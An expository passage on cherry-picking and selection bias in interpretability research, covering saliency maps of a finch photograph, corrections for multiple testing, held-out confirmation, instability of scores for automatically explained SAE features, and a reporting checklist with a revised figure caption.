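Combining four methods, three layers, five levels of smoothing and four seeds gives 240 possible maps of a single photograph. If she settled on a method first, then a layer and so on, she might look at only 16 of them, but she would still keep the best-looking map at every step.

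Exclusion rules are also a form of selection. In one experiment with SAE features from the language model Pythia-160M, 258 features responded to at least one passage in a sample of 10,000, but only 143 responded to ten or more. A study that required ten examples per feature would drop the features that responded to the fewest passages, almost half of the 258.

A good selection rule lets someone else produce the same figure from the same data. "The first eight finches by file name" and "eight finches drawn at random with seed 0" both do this, but "representative examples" doesn't. A researcher who picked the picture by eye can report it as "the clearest of 20 maps". This is less reproducible, but readers can use it to judge how much to discount what they see.

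### Correcting for the number of tests

Suppose she tests each of 240 units, at a 5% significance level, for whether it responds more strongly to photographs with beaks. If none of them really does, she should still expect 0.05 × 240 = 12 false positives, and she is practically certain to get at least one, as in the dead-salmon experiment.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 240 tests, a unit counts as significant only if its *p*-value is at most 0.05 ÷ 240, or about 0.00021. This keeps the chance of even one false positive at or below 5%, but it can miss many real effects.

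The Benjamini-Hochberg correction tolerates a few false positives in order to find more real effects. It sorts the *m* *p*-values from smallest to largest and looks for the highest rank *i* at which

*pᵢ* ≤ (*i* ÷ *m*) × 0.05

Every unit up to that rank counts as significant. On average, at most 5% of these units are false positives if the tests are independent or positively related.

Suppose 20 of the 240 units have *p*-values below 0.05, and the six smallest are as follows (all numbers for the finch and the beak neuron are still invented):

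| Rank | *p*-value | Bonferroni limit | Benjamini-Hochberg limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.00021 | 0.00021 |
| 2 | 0.00012 | 0.00021 | 0.00042 |
| 3 | 0.00070 | 0.00021 | 0.00063 |
| 4 | 0.00080 | 0.00021 | 0.00083 |
| 5 | 0.00100 | 0.00021 | 0.00104 |
| 6 | 0.00240 | 0.00021 | 0.00125 |

If all the later units also exceed their limits, Bonferroni keeps two and Benjamini-Hochberg keeps five. Benjamini-Hochberg keeps the third unit, even though it exceeds its limit, because the fifth is within its limit.

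Neither correction works well when the *p*-values come from a small number of randomised networks. With 100 networks, *p* can't fall below 1/101, and reaching the Bonferroni limit of 1/4,800 would take 4,799 networks. Repeating the selection in each randomised network requires fewer networks. The researcher records the score of the best unit in each of 100 randomised networks, whichever unit that is, and compares her trained network's best score with those 100 scores. If three of them equal or exceed it, *p* is 4/101, or about 0.04, which already accounts for the choice among 240 units.

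All these methods depend on an honest count. If she tested three layers and reports one, she made 720 comparisons instead of 240.

### Finding and confirming on separate photographs

A researcher who has browsed through pictures usually has no list of tests to correct for. She can still check what she found on photographs that had no part in finding it:

1. Divide the photographs into two sets before looking at any maps.
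2. Explore the first set freely.
3. Write down the claim, the unit or method, the settings, the measure and the result that would count against the claim.
4. Run that one test on the second set and report the result, whatever it is.

Suppose 20% of all photographs show a beak and none of the 240 units responds to beaks. Among the 50 photographs that most activate a unit, about 10 will show a beak by chance. The unit with the most beaks will typically have about 18, or 36%, which looks like a clear preference. On a new set of photographs, the same unit should have only about 10.

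The two sets have to be independent, so if a photographer took ten pictures of the same finch in a row, all ten belong in the same set. The second set can be used only once. If the claim fails and the researcher goes back to find a better unit, she needs new photographs to test that one. If she selected among random seeds, the result may hold only for the network she kept. New photographs can't test that, so she has to train new networks.

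Splitting the data leaves fewer photographs for each step, which is a problem when beaks are rare. But her 500 finches are already close to a confirmation set. If she chose the published map, the method and the settings after looking at only 20 photographs, the other 480 did not influence those choices, so selection barely affects the medians for the whole set. That would not be true if she had adjusted the smoothing to improve those medians.

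### How much a random draw can change a score

Choosing examples at random prevents cherry-picking, but the result may still depend on which examples happen to come up. An experiment from July 2026 measured this for automatic explanations of SAE features in two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B. For each feature, the researchers took the 100 passages that activated it most and drew ten at random, repeating this five times. After each draw, a language model wrote an explanation of the feature. They rated the explanations with four automated scores:

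- Simulation is the correlation between the feature's real activations and those a language model predicts from the explanation.
- Detection and fuzzing are the tests that Heap and colleagues used, for activating passages and activating tokens respectively.
- Purity measures whether the passages that express the described concept are also the ones that activate the feature most.

In separate runs, the researchers varied the text collection, the model that wrote the explanations, the wording of the explanations and the type of SAE. They then estimated how much of the variation in scores came from each source. These are three of the five sources for Pythia-160M:

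| Score | Draw of examples | Text collection | Type of SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 50% | 38% | 2% |
| Detection | 20% | 60% | 1% |
| Fuzzing | 11% | 48% | 0% |
| Purity | 63% | 24% | 0% |

Excluding differences between features, the draw of examples accounted for 47% of the variation in simulation scores for Apertus-8B, and the type of SAE accounted for 3%. If a paper reports a higher simulation score for a new type of SAE, a different draw of examples could easily explain the gap.

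An average can hide this kind of instability. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how much of the variation in scores comes from stable differences between features. With *K* scores per feature, a common version is

ICC = (*B* − *W*) ÷ (*B* + (*K* − 1)*W*)

where *B* is the mean square between features and *W* is the mean square within them. An ICC of 1 means that every feature gets the same score each time, and an ICC near 0 or below means that a feature's score in one draw says nothing useful about its score in the next. Consider three features scored in two draws:

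| Case | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Average in each draw | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 0.9, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.5 | 0.3, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.5 | 0.95 |
| Unstable | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.6, 0.8 | 0.3, 0.5 | 0.6, 0.5 | −0.36 |

The averages are identical, but the stable case is the only one where the scores show which feature is easiest to explain. In the experiment, the ICC between draws was negative for simulation and purity, and the researchers treat anything below 0.5 as poor reliability.

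Many papers show only the features with the highest scores, so it also matters whether the same features rank highest each time. The Jaccard index of two lists is the number of features they share divided by the number of distinct features in both. For two random lists of *k* features out of *N*, the index is about *k* ÷ (2*N* − *k*). The Jaccard lift is the observed index divided by this value. A lift of 1 means the lists overlap no more than random ones would.

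For simulation scores, the top-ten lists from different draws had an average lift of 0.82 on Pythia-160M and 0.97 on Apertus-8B. With roughly 240 features, as for Pythia-160M, two lists that share a single feature already have a lift of about 2.5, so most pairs of lists had no feature in common. One shared feature is also enough to pass the researchers' threshold, a lift of 2, which makes that threshold very lenient for lists of ten. The lists overlapped more for fuzzing scores, with lifts of 6.2 on Pythia-160M and 4.5 on Apertus-8B.

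For one feature, all five explanations described algebraic equations in nearly the same words, but their simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. All five had a detection score of 0.65. Similar explanations therefore don't show that the scores are stable.

The draw of examples may not explain all of the variation, however. The average simulation score over all the Pythia-160M features ranged from −0.12 in one draw to 0.52 in another. If chance had affected each feature's examples independently, its effects would have largely cancelled out, and the averages would have differed by only a few hundredths. Apertus-8B had almost the same averages in the same order. The draws therefore seem to differ in something that affects every feature at once, perhaps the passages used for scoring, which the researchers also suspect. Either way, a score from a single run is weak evidence, but drawing more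 examples for each explanation may not make it more reliable.

The experiment used one scoring model and one layer of each language model, and the researchers don't claim that the proportions hold elsewhere.

### Why outsiders often can't detect selection afterwards

*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* imagines a bank that rejects a woman's loan application. The bank says it prefers explanations that change as few facts as possible. By that rule, it should tell her that she would have got the loan if she had been a man. Instead, it tells her that she needed €10,000 more in income and two more years of work experience. Both explanations are true, but the one the bank gave is cherry-picked because the other ranks higher by the bank's own criterion.

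The paper then tests whether an auditor would notice. It uses DiCE, a program that searches randomly for such explanations, on a census dataset called Adult, with ten random seeds per person. The provider claims to report the explanation with the fewest changes but secretly avoids any that change sex, relationship or marital status. All of the explanations reported for the first ten people are consistent with this claim, but eight of those for the first 100 are not.

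If 8% of cases expose the provider, an auditor who checks ten at random will find none of them about 43% of the time. The auditor would need to check 36 cases to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. This auditor also has the code, the seeds and all ten explanations for each person, which outsiders rarely have.

A provider can also choose the criterion after seeing the results. In another example, five explanations are available for the same applicant. Counting the changes favours an explanation that alters her gender, while measuring the overall distance between the original and altered applicant favours one that doesn't. Either criterion would look reasonable in a report.

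Quality measures don't reliably reveal the selection either. When DiCE ran with many seeds, the variation between runs was often larger than the effect of hiding the sensitive attributes. In 25 of 100 paired comparisons, the restricted explanations changed fewer facts on average than the unrestricted ones, so they looked better by that measure.

Reproducing a published result shows that the stated procedure can produce it, but not that the provider didn't try other seeds, settings or criteria first. The paper therefore recommends fixing as much as possible in advance, for instance by declaring the seeds or always averaging over several. It also recommends stating search limits in iterations instead of minutes, because a faster computer would search further in the same time.

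These results come from one dataset and mostly from one random search method. Many saliency methods always give the same map for a given network and photograph, so a researcher can't rerun them until she likes the result. But she can still change the method, the settings, the reference input and the photograph. If she fixed these choices in a dated public file before the experiment, readers could check the paper against it, though the file wouldn't prove that she made no maps before writing it.

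### What papers disclose about selection

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used attribution graphs to study Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. An attribution graph shows how features influence one another and the model's output on a single prompt. They report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They describe their published examples as success cases and existence proofs, and as "undoubtedly a biased sample".

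Lindsey and colleagues also report how often they saw one of their best-known findings, that a model writing rhyming poetry sometimes activates features for the rhyming word before it starts the line. They found such features in about half of the poems they investigated. They add that in the other half, the model may not have planned the rhyme, or their tool may have missed the features.

To check a graph, they changed the features in the original model and measured the effect on other features and the output. They named and grouped the features before measuring these effects, so they couldn't adjust the names to fit the results. But they chose the case studies before running these checks, so the checks support the individual cases without showing how common the mechanisms are.

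"About a quarter" is much more informative than no rate at all, but the number of prompts matters too. If the rate came from 5 of 20 prompts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 11% to 47%. If it came from 50 of 200, the range would be 20% to 31%. These ranges are Wilson intervals. For an observed share *p* of *n* cases, the 95% Wilson interval is

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

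The simpler interval *p* ± 1.96√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) fails for small samples. If all 20 cases succeeded, it would run from 100% to 100%, while the Wilson interval would run from 84% to 100%.

In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) tested whether language models that explain an automated agent's actions would justify its mistakes. Two of the three models each did so in 16 of 20 cases (Wilson interval 58% to 92%), and the third did so in 19 of 20 (76% to 99%). The intervals overlap considerably, and Raval and colleagues don't claim that the third model is worse.

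The intervals account only for chance, and they assume that the 20 cases are a random sample. Raval and colleagues admit that their records don't show how they selected the cases from 200 time steps, so they can't rule out cherry-picking. They also wrote down the exact definition of a mistake only after running the experiment.

The missing selection rule could matter more than the small sample. Suppose the 200 steps contained 60 mistakes and the model justified 16 of the 20 they selected. Its rate over all 60 would be 27% if it justified none of the other 40 and 93% if it justified all of them. Those extremes are unlikely, but readers can't narrow the range without the rule. The admission is useful because readers can see from it that 80% describes these 20 cases and may not apply to others.

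### What this costs

Computing the extra maps for the finch takes little time. An edge detector needs almost no computation, and a simple gradient map needs only one forward and one backward pass through the network. Drawing 500 beak boxes takes longer, perhaps two hours at 15 seconds each. Training a network on shuffled labels takes about as much computation as training the original, so it makes sense to try a network with random weights first.

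Anthropic says it takes a few hours of human effort to understand the circuits in an attribution graph for a prompt of only tens of words. At three hours each, 100 random prompts would take 300 hours. Ten would take 30 hours, but if three of them gave a satisfying result, the Wilson interval would run from 11% to 60%. A sample that small would show only very roughly whether the method usually fails, nearly always works or falls somewhere in between.

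A researcher who can't take a random sample can still report how many things she tried and why she chose each example, since keeping track of both takes almost no effort. She can also put the full distribution and the maps at fixed percentiles in an appendix, so that the main figure needs only a longer caption.

### A checklist and a new caption

| What authors should report | What reviewers should ask |
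|---|---|
| The exact claim: something exists, is typical or depends on learning | Does the caption claim more than this? |
| The selection rule and when they fixed it | Could someone else pick the same examples? |
| How many images, units, methods, settings and seeds they tried | Does the count include unpublished attempts? |
| The reference population, its size and the example's percentile | Does the population match the claim? |
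| The strongest baseline that ignores the model, and a randomised model | Are the settings the same for all of them? |
| The number of tests and the correction, or a separate confirmation set | Did anyone use the confirmation set earlier? |
| Counts with intervals, and the spread over several draws or seeds | Would another draw change the conclusion? |

For automatically explained features, authors should also name the text collection, the model that wrote the explanations and the way they sampled the examples.

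The researcher's original caption was "the network looks at the beak". A caption that her evidence supports would be:

> This saliency map of a finch photograph was chosen by eye as the clearest of the first 20 maps. The box around the beak contains 62% of the map's positive attribution, which is the 96th percentile among 500 finch photographs (median 29%). On the same photograph, the share is 41% for an edge detector (median 27%) and 38% for a copy of the network with random weights (median 26%). The saliency map has a larger share in the box than the edge map on 270 of the 500 photographs (54%, 95% interval 49.6% to 58.3%).

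The new caption has about 90 words instead of six, and it no longer says what the network looks at. If the journal allows her only one sentence, she should keep the selection rule and the three medians, because they show most directly that the picture is an exception and that the trained network's usual lead is small.
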